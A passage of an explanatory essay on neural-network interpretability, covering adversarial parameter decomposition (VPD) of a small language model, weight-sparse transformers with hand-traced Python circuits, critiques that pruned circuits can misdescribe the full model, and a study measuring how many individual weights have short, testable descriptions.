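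Their own method, published in June 2025, replaces full-sized components with rank-one subcomponents. For a matrix of 768 by 3,072, a subcomponent takes 3,840 numbers instead of 2.4 million. It also replaces the gradients with small auxiliary networks, which predict each subcomponent's causal importance g on each input. An importance of 0 means that we can remove the subcomponent, and 1 means that we can't. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each subcomponent by a random mask:

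m = g + (1 − g) r

Here r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can be scaled to any strength from zero to full. Training brings the masked network's output close to the original's, and a penalty on Σ gᵖ keeps the importances low.

Random masks detect the cancelling parts in our example. If the auxiliary networks give B and C an importance of 0, the masks will usually scale them by different amounts, so they no longer fully cancel and the output changes by about 1.2 (root mean square). Training then has to raise their importance.

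Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the expected parts in all three earlier toy networks, and the subcomponents no longer shrank. They also succeeded with two harder networks where the attribution-based method had failed, one of them a deeper version of the network whose functions span layers. But each subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, so we have to combine several of them to reconstruct a computation that spans several layers. This is easy in a toy network where we know which ones belong together.

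### Masks chosen to do damage

Random masks test the typical case and can miss the worst one. Suppose 100 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half of them up and half down. Random masks typically change the total by about 0.3. Removing only the subcomponents that lower the output changes it by 5.

Braun and colleagues found that such masks could make a decomposition trained only on random ones perform worse than chance. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD (May 2026), therefore adds an adversary. At each training step, gradient ascent adjusts a set of masks to do as much damage as possible, and training then makes the decomposition more resistant to them. The full loss is a weighted sum of five terms:

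| Term | Quantity that training reduces | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover | Squared entries of Δ | Parts add up to the weights |
| Importance | Σ gᵖ at each token position | Few parts needed |
| Random masks | KL divergence from the original output | Removal in any combination |
| Adversarial masks | The same, with the most damaging masks found | Removal in any combination |
| Frequency | Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + total of gᵖ over the batch) | Simplicity |

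The leftover matrix Δ always has an importance of 0, so the masks can remove it too. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the importance term closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The frequency term is needed because a rank-one subcomponent can still take part in two unrelated computations. This seemed to happen in some decompositions, with one computation occurring when the input pointed strongly along v and the other when it pointed the opposite way. Suppose such a subcomponent matters at 100 positions in a batch, 50 for each computation. The importance term is 100 whether or not we split the subcomponent in two. The frequency term is 100 × log₂(101) ≈ 666 for the single subcomponent and 2 × 50 × log₂(51) ≈ 567 for the pair, so adding it makes training favor the split.

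Letting the adversary choose different masks for each text would make the test too strict. In a network with superposition, the 100 small effects in our example may be ordinary interference, and we would like to count those subcomponents as unneeded. Braun and colleagues therefore evaluate VPD with masks that must be the same for every text in a batch. The adversary can then still reveal a fault that affects many texts, but accidental noise in a single text has little effect on the result.

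### A language model in 10,000 subcomponents

They applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into at most 38,912 subcomponents in total. About 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

Those 205 parts contain fewer than 800,000 numbers, compared with 28 million in the 24 matrices. But this reduction applies only to one position at a time. All 10,000 parts together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the complete list isn't much shorter than the weights it replaces, and may be longer.

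Many subcomponents can be described briefly. In the second attention layer, one responds to "and", "or", "but" and "&", and another responds mostly to words that locate something in time, such as "December" and "2002". To test this, the researchers showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. When the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, subcomponents scored about as well as the features of ordinary transcoders. This shows that the passages have something in common, but not that a description of them predicts how the subcomponent affects the output.

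Removing subcomponents is a better test of that. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, and removing one subcomponent from the last attention layer makes "his" the most likely word instead. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing two MLP subcomponents lowers this to 0.046, and much of the probability moves to other closing symbols, as we would expect if the two specify which bracket to close. Ordinary pruning finds much smaller circuits, but they fail under adversarial masks, so a fuller account of "her" requires 150 subcomponents. Even with these 150, adversarial masks can lower the probability of "her" to 0.443.

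VPD is especially useful in attention layers, where it doesn't assume that each head does a separate job. The second layer has 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, and the 720 pairs they form make up nearly all of the layer's query-key products. One pair is important at almost every token and directs attention to recent tokens. Its weights are largest in the head we would normally call the previous-token head, but they are substantial in others too. When the researchers removed the pair's contribution, attention to recent tokens disappeared in every head that had attended strongly to them.

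The same query subcomponent also works with a key subcomponent for punctuation and line breaks to direct attention to the previous boundary in the text. Another query subcomponent responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" and directs attention back to "it" or "there", mainly in two heads. Sometimes the attention goes to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

How VPD compares with transcoders depends on how the transcoders are trained. With all four MLP layers replaced, VPD raised cross-entropy less than ordinary transcoders with the same number of active parts. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, could do better than VPD under the conditions they were trained for. Some of these raised cross-entropy by only 0.18 when each layer received the original model's activations, but by about 3 when errors could pass from layer to layer. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in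 both cases. Running the same comparison with individual neurons would be useful, since Arora and colleagues found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do.

### Editing the emoticons

If a subcomponent does what its description suggests, we should be able to rewrite it by hand. Braun and colleagues found six subcomponents in the third MLP layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They chose one and left its reading direction v alone. They replaced its writing direction u with the direction that raises the score of the token "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces:

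W′ = W − (u + αd)vᵀ

Here d is the unembedding direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The term αd has a minus sign because emoticons produce a negative value along v. Like a ROME edit, this is a rank-one change to an MLP matrix, but ROME calculates both vectors for each new fact. Here the decomposition had already supplied v.

The edit worked. A larger α made "o" more likely but also changed other predictions more. The researchers compared the edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. They measured the KL divergence from the original model on the 20 tokens either side of each emoticon, and on other text. LoRA trained on 10 examples changed predictions for the nearby tokens less than the manual edit did, but changed predictions on other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA changed both less than the manual edit did.

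Goodfire, where four of the eight researchers work, says in its *Paper Summary* that the edited model predicts all emoticons as shocked faces. The test doesn't establish this, because it included only tokens on which the edited subcomponent was active and would miss any emoticon handled by the other five subcomponents. The researchers also say they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it, so most behaviors may be harder to isolate.

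The manual edit needs no training examples, which could matter when correct examples are hard to collect. In this comparison, though, the LoRA examples also depended on the decomposition, because the researchers used the subcomponent to find the emoticons.

### What the subcomponents leave out

If VPD had separated the needed subcomponents from the unneeded ones perfectly, masking would not affect the model's predictions. In practice, it makes them noticeably worse:

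| Weights used | Cross-entropy | Training compute recovered (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82 |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8 |

The last column gives the point in the original model's training when it predicted as well as the simplified model. For example, a model described by its 205 needed subcomponents per token predicts about as well as the original did after 12 percent of its training. These percentages look low partly because progress slows late in training, so a rise of 0.01 in cross-entropy corresponds to 18 percent less training compute. Still, the losses are not trivial, since a rise from 2.71 to 3.02 means that the geometric mean probability of the right token falls by about a quarter.

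Adversarial masks expose a more serious weakness. The KL divergence from the original output is 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, 25 after 160 steps, and 40 after 320. Giving all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a divergence of at most 10.8. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore makes the model much worse than one that guesses at random.

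Braun and colleagues reply that we should care most about the removals we might carry out. If we removed the subcomponents for biology, it would be an unlikely coincidence for that choice to match the noise on some other topic. This is a fair defence of the method as an editing tool, but it means that an importance of 0 predicts what happens only under some removals. The researchers say they don't yet know how much robustness is enough, though they expect that later versions can be substantially more robust.

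VPD also left out the embedding table, which this model uses at both its input and its output. The table contains about 39 million parameters (50,277 tokens with 768 numbers each), more than half of the model, though each row does correspond to a known token.

A list of subcomponents also doesn't explain how they interact. Braun and colleagues draw graphs of how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but we can't calculate the model's output from such a graph. The researchers have only begun to study how subcomponents combine when several feed the same MLP unit, which depends on the unit's activation function. Turner and colleagues expected decomposed weights to interfere with one another, much as transcoder features do. This is hard to dismiss, because the pentagon's five subcomponents interfere even though each one matches its feature exactly.

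Larger models will be harder to decompose. One proposal is a targeted decomposition, which would use only one kind of text and recover only the subcomponents that matter for that text. It should take less compute, and it might be enough for someone who wants to edit one behavior. But a subcomponent that looks unneeded on legal documents could still be essential for computer code, so we couldn't assume that the results hold on other text.

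### Parts of the network or products of the objective

VPD finds parts that minimise a loss designed by researchers, so some of what it finds may reflect the loss more than the network. Two results give some reassurance. In toy networks, VPD recovered parts that the researchers had identified independently. And when Braun and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the usual number, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 each time (counted slightly differently from the figure above). Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever they had room for more, and many of the extra ones were narrower versions of the old ones.

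But the number of subcomponents also depends on the penalties. A higher importance penalty leaves fewer of them active, and a lower frequency penalty tends to leave fewer, broader ones. Braun and colleagues tuned both, and they acknowledge that they have no principled way to measure how simple a subcomponent is.

A further difficulty is that the importances come from a separate transformer, whose input is the model's activations over a whole passage, including tokens after the one in question. Based on the dimensions given in the paper, this transformer has roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. The subcomponents are fixed, and we can study them without it. But the claim that only 205 of them matter at a given token depends on the transformer, which nobody has interpreted.

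Rerunning VPD on the same model gives only partial agreement. The researchers ran it from five random starts, matched each vector with the most similar one from another run, and averaged the cosine similarities:

| Vectors compared | Average best similarity between runs |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
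| Transcoders trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |

The agreement is far above chance, but a similarity of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. Whole subcomponents agree less because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions. The average might also combine subcomponents that recur closely with others that don't recur at all.

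Some disagreement is to be expected, since different decompositions can be equally good. Suppose the network always needs two subcomponents together. Then

u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ

so we can replace them with two others that have the same sum. Both versions use two subcomponents on the same inputs, and the importance and frequency penalties can't distinguish them. Grouping subcomponents that work together should remove this ambiguity. When Braun and colleagues compared groups instead, however, the similarity rose only to 0.32, although they hadn't tuned the grouping carefully. They suggest that a network may have a whole range of equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set of parts.

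All five runs also started from the same trained model. To learn whether a subcomponent recurs when someone retrains the network, we would have to decompose a second model and align its residual stream with that of the first. Low similarity between the two decompositions could come from the networks or from VPD, since the results of repeated VPD runs don't fully match even on one network.

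## Training networks so that single weights can be read

Parameter decomposition is applied to a network after training. We can instead restrict the weights during training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers in which nearly every weight is exactly zero. In the sparsest ones, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A hidden unit with a few connections should be easier to describe than one with thousands.

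### Keeping most weights at zero

The researchers train the network as usual, except that after each update they keep only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Updates also apply to the zero weights, so the network can drop one connection and start using another. For example, suppose a matrix can keep two of its four weights, which are currently 0.90, 0.03, 0 and 0. An update changes them to 0.90, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.01. The first and third are now the largest, so the four become 0.90, 0, 0.04 and 0.

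The models start dense and become sparser over the first half of training. The limit on nonzero weights applies to the attention and MLP matrices, the biases and the token embeddings. The main exception is a full table that scores each possible next token based on the current token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, which are easy to read because each one connects two tokens. The table also means that the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. Gao and colleagues limit the activations too, so that only about a quarter are nonzero in most places in the model.

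Sparsity also rules out most rotations of the residual stream, because they would exceed the limit on nonzero weights. For example, rotating the pair of weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), which has two nonzero weights instead of one. Training under the limit therefore favors features that line up with single entries of the stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. The order of the channels is still arbitrary.

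### Cutting a model down to one task

The models learned from Python code. To see how the models worked, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. They then pruned the model as much as they could while keeping it accurate on one task. The part that remains is the circuit for that task.

Pruning removes nodes. A node is an MLP hidden unit, one entry of a query, key or value, or a channel at the point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has an adjustable number τ. If τ is positive, the node works normally. Otherwise its activation stays fixed at its average over the training text. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce

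task cross-entropy + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of keeping a node. Switching a node on or off is a sudden step, so the calculation borrows the slope of an S-shaped curve. In most experiments, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit with a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 0.86. They tuned the settings separately for each model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time.

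Averaged across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When the researchers fixed the circuit's nodes at their average values and left the rest of the sparse model intact, the model's performance on the task collapsed.

Because a small circuit can still be hard to read, Gao and colleagues worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because they looked simple, so the other 17 may be less clear.

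### Closing a string, weight by weight

In Python, a piece of text that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The sparse model's circuit for this task has 12 nodes and only nine edges:

| | From | To | Role of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Channel 207 | Hidden unit 863 | Detects an opening double quote |
| 2 | Channel 205 | Hidden unit 2790 | Detects an opening single quote |
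| 3 | Hidden unit 863 | Channel 985 | Marks the position of a double quote |
| 4 | Hidden unit 2790 | Channel 985 | Marks the position of a single quote |
| 5 | Hidden unit 863 | Channel 460 | Makes the channel positive for a double quote |
| 6 | Hidden unit 2790 | Channel 460 | Makes the channel negative for a single quote |
| 7 | Channel 985 | Key | Directs attention to the opening quote |
| 8 | Channel 460 | Value | Passes on the type of quote |
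| 9 | Value | Channel 83 | Writes the type at the current position |

The first six weights, in the first MLP layer, turn separate signals for the two quotation marks into one channel that marks where a string opens and another that marks which kind of quotation mark opened it. The last three belong to one attention head in a later layer. The head's query is nearly the same for every token, so the key alone determines where the head attends.

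Suppose the opening quote has an attention score of 8 and the 20 other tokens so far have scores of 0. The softmax gives the quote e⁸/(e⁸ + 20) = 0.99 of the attention. If the value is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head passes on about 0.99 or −0.99. The model then uses channel 83 to favor the matching closing quote. (These numbers are made up, but Gao and colleagues describe the same steps.)

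Each of the nine weights has a short description, and we can trace the two nodes it connects back to tokens because each node has few connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the nine weights as both sufficient and necessary for the task.

The description is slightly simplified. Across all kinds of Python text, cross-entropy rose by 0.000026 per token when the researchers replaced the query with a constant, and by 0.000147 when they set it to zero. The constant therefore reproduces most, but not all, of the query's effect.

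The circuit also covers only one task. It uses nine of the 41 edges that connect its two hidden units, query-key pair and value to the rest of the network. Only some of the nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the full range of training text. Gao and colleagues found a similar circuit in another sparse model, which had only four layers. This is encouraging evidence that the method recurs, although they describe the resemblance only in general terms.

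### Using a circuit to predict mistakes

A better test of a description is whether it predicts behavior nobody has seen from the model. Gao and colleagues tried this with a circuit that determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or with the two needed for a list inside another list.

The circuit detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a simple list has an average of 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested list has 2/10 = 0.2, so the circuit closes both correctly. But if the nested list continues to 40 tokens, its average falls to 2/40 = 0.05 and the circuit closes it with only one bracket. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the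 circuit close a simple list with two brackets.

Both predicted mistakes occurred. On long nested lists, the unpruned model's accuracy fell as the activation of the averaging channel fell. This is stronger evidence than the size of the circuit, because the researchers worked out the prediction from the weights and then tested it on the whole model. But dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so we can't identify this particular circuit from that mistake without also looking at the channel.

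The bracket circuit is harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model, and parts left out of the short description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues also removed some redundant nodes by hand and strengthened others to compensate. A third circuit tracks whether a variable holds text or a set of items. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. The researchers describe this explanation as partial, and they doubt that anyone could easily trace either of these circuits without already knowing the task.

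### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Much of the difference arises because graphics chips do most of their computation by multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the block multipliers can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do about 60 trillion.

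Better software would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that some of it would remain, because any chip needs extra circuitry to send each weight to a different place. They conclude that weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones. They also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and better predictions, since it has more places to put each connection. If the remaining nodes have several roles only because the models are too narrow, wider sparse models might eliminate such nodes. Gao and colleagues also consider a less hopeful possibility, that a little sharing of nodes between roles is always useful to a network.

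Leo Gao (2025), in a forum summary of *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, says the main aim is to train one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. Daniel Kokotajlo asked in reply how the method could scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two hidden units and two attention channels. This seems to me the right question, because although the individual weights in such a circuit might all be readable, a person would still have to understand how thousands of them work together.

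### Bridges to a dense model

Sparse models might help to explain dense ones even if they can't replace them. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two with bridges. Before every attention and MLP layer, one part of a bridge converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another part converts it back.

Besides training the two streams to match, the researchers run text through the first layers of one model, pass the activations through a bridge, and finish the computation in the other model. Training reduces the KL divergence between the resulting output and the dense model's normal output. This encourages the sparse model to perform roughly the same computation as the dense one at each layer, instead of reaching the same output by a different route.

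A bridge can then convert an edit to the sparse model into an edit to the dense one. Suppose a sparse channel has an activation of 0.8 after a double quote and −0.6 after a single one. To make a double quote imitate a single one, we change the activation by −1.4. If the bridge connects this channel to three entries of the dense stream with weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.2, we add −0.7, 0 and 0.28 to those entries.

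When the researchers made this kind of edit on a string with a double quote, the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. Editing a channel that represents whether a line of code should end in a colon also raised the dense model's probability of a colon, but less steeply.

The edits show that a feature with a simple role in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model as expected. They don't show that the dense model uses an equivalent of the nine weights to close strings, and the dense model's own weights are no easier to read. Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand and call these results preliminary.

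### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

The most serious objection concerns pruning. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one. The circuits looked readable, but several did not describe what the full model was doing.

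A small circuit that performs a task doesn't prove that the full model had learned the task. In one task, the model has to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach" with "he" or "she", and a circuit of about 10 nodes is enough. Drori then changed the task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would learn this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right answer more than 95 percent of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit.

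Some circuits also worked differently from the model they came from. For the ordinary pronoun task, one head in the full model attended strongly to the name. The pruned circuit had no queries or keys, so the same head spread its attention evenly over all the tokens. The circuit still got the answer because it kept only value entries that were active on names and almost inactive on other tokens.

Pruning could also change what a node represented. One node responded to male names in the full model, but in the pruned model it responded to female names with a negative activation. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

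Drori's last experiment shows how this can lead to wrong predictions. The model sees a sentence such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and should continue with "him", meaning Leo. All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so two rules fit them equally well:

| Second name in the sentence | Use the first person's gender | Use the opposite of the second person's gender |
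|---|---|---|
| Mia | him | him |
| Alex (male) | him | her |

The full model was right on 89 percent of sentences with two genders and 81 percent of those with one, so it mostly used the first rule. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that did well on the sentences used for pruning. Many of them gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when both people had the same gender, so they evidently used the second rule. This resembles the horse network's answer for the pig, except that here pruning a single trained model produced circuits that disagreed with it and with one another.

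### Why pruning finds the wrong circuit

Normalisation may partly explain how a few nodes that contributed little to the full model's answer can produce a confident answer on their own after pruning. Suppose the full model's final stream has a length of 10 and a component of 2 in the direction of the right answer. Pruning reduces the length to 1 and the component to 0.5. Normalisation divides by the length, so the component becomes 0.2 in the full model and 0.5 in the pruned one.

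Drori tested this by making the pruned model use the full model's normalisation. The circuits became much larger, as expected. They generalised better in a large model but worse in a smaller one, so normalisation can't be the only cause.

Commenters suggested others. One, who works on parameter decomposition, said that when pruning removes many nodes at once, it can remove important ones whose effects happen to cancel. They recommended letting an adversary restore any combination of the removed nodes, a safeguard that VPD also uses. Another asked whether pruning had merely found a circuit that works by chance, as a large enough pile of randomly shaped metal would contain a usable screw. Earlier work that Drori had cited supports this worry, because it showed that pruning alone can make networks with random weights perform well on image tasks, even though such networks contain no learned circuit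 to find.

We don't know how many of these failures would also occur in Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori replaced removed activations with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits in these models, though one commenter had generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, far more than one would hope for.

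Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that replacing activations with their averages is a lenient test. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other text, and this was much harder for their early circuits to pass. The team's best defence is the evidence that doesn't depend on pruning, especially the bracket mistakes, which also appeared in the full model.

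Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, not that sparse training is. I agree with this distinction, because a wrongly pruned circuit is weak evidence about whether the original weights have simple roles. We have to test those weights in the full model to find out.

### Testing one weight at a time

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim made the most direct measurement so far of whether trained weights are readable. They set nonzero MLP weights to zero, one at a time, in four models: Gao and colleagues' sparse code model, a sparse and a dense model from Drori's experiments, and Pythia-70M, another dense language model.

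A language model then used the places where the change had the greatest effect to write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a small program that returns yes or no for every token. For one weight in the code model, the rule checked whether the token was "import" or "from".

To score a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule says yes. They measure the proportion of the damage that this repairs, which they call recovery:

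recovery = 1 − (CE with the rule − original CE) / (CE without the weight − original CE)

CE stands for cross-entropy. They then restore the weight only where the rule's answer is *no* and calculate the same proportion, which they call the inverse. A good rule has high recovery and a low inverse.

Suppose the original cross-entropy is 2.3400, and removing the weight raises it to 2.3410. Restoring the weight only on tokens that match the rule gives 2.3401, and restoring it only on the other tokens gives 2.3409. The recovery is 1 − 0.0001/0.0010 = 0.9, and the inverse is 1 − 0.0009/0.0010 = 0.1. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim accept a rule if its recovery is at least 0.75 and its inverse is at most 0.25. The rule must also match no more than half of the tokens, because a rule that matched every token would have a recovery of 1 without explaining anything.

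The "import" rule had a recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0. Some rules did even better, such as one about the word "as" for a weight in Drori's sparse model, which had a recovery of 1.22 and an inverse of −0.22. The model predicted slightly better with the weight active only where the rule applied than with it active everywhere, so the weight did a little harm elsewhere, as an interference weight would. The online post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives freedom from interference weights as the main advantage of weight sparsity, but this example suggests that a sparse model can still have some.

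### How many weights pass

A rule can pass by luck, especially when the researchers choose the best of 100, so they scored the rules again on ten separate samples of text that had not been used to write them. They call a weight robustly interpretable if its rule still passes and its score is reliably higher than an uninterpretable weight would get. For example, a rule that selects 40 percent of tokens at random should have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6.

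| Model | Robustly interpretable nonzero weights (percent) |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The code model also had an easier task, since Python has few keywords and strict punctuation rules.

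Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim give higher figures in two abstracts, based on looser criteria. Their paper's abstract gives 12 to 31 percent as the share of weights in sparse models that have a single short description. A conference abstract of the work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35 percent for sparse models and 5 to 9 percent for dense ones. If a rule needs to pass on only one new sample, some weights will pass by chance. On Pythia, only 47 percent of the variation in scores between weights remained after allowing for differences between samples, compared with 85 to 90 percent on the sparse models. The stricter criterion therefore removes most of the apparently readable weights in dense models.

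The percentages also depend on which language model writes the rules. Across the four models tried, the share of weights that passed varied by up to 30 percentage points, and stronger models found more good rules, but the order of the four networks stayed the same. The true rates could be higher than the table suggests, because a short program can't easily check for some patterns, such as whether a passage refers to a person. Weights with very small effects were also harder to describe.

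Whether a weight passes can depend on which rules are permitted. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote while a string is still open. The best rule using only the current token scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. Allowing rules to use up to eight earlier tokens raised the best score to 0.83, and the weight passed.

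Most nonzero weights failed even in the best model. The researchers add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are readable. Knowing that two nodes have no direct connection is useful, but it doesn't help us describe the nonzero weights.

### When a weight matters and what it does

We can learn more from the individual weights than from the hidden unit they lead to. One unit in the code model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero incoming weights. According to the rules that describe these weights, some matter for one-digit numbers, some for two-digit numbers and others for three-digit numbers. In Drori's sparse model, a unit that looks like a detector of words such as "said" and "whispered" also has weights that lower its activation for "thought" and "believed". We would miss these differences if we gave each unit only one name.

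The study only partly tests whether the rules capture a stable meaning. The rules are short and hold on new text, although that text resembles the training text. The study doesn't check whether retraining a model from another random start produces the same weights. When a weight is changed, it tests only predictions of where the effect will occur.

Knowing which inputs a weight matters for is not enough to know what it does. In the horse network, the weight from "has hooves" matters only for animals with hooves. This would still be true if the weight were −1 instead of 1, but hooves would then count against "horse".
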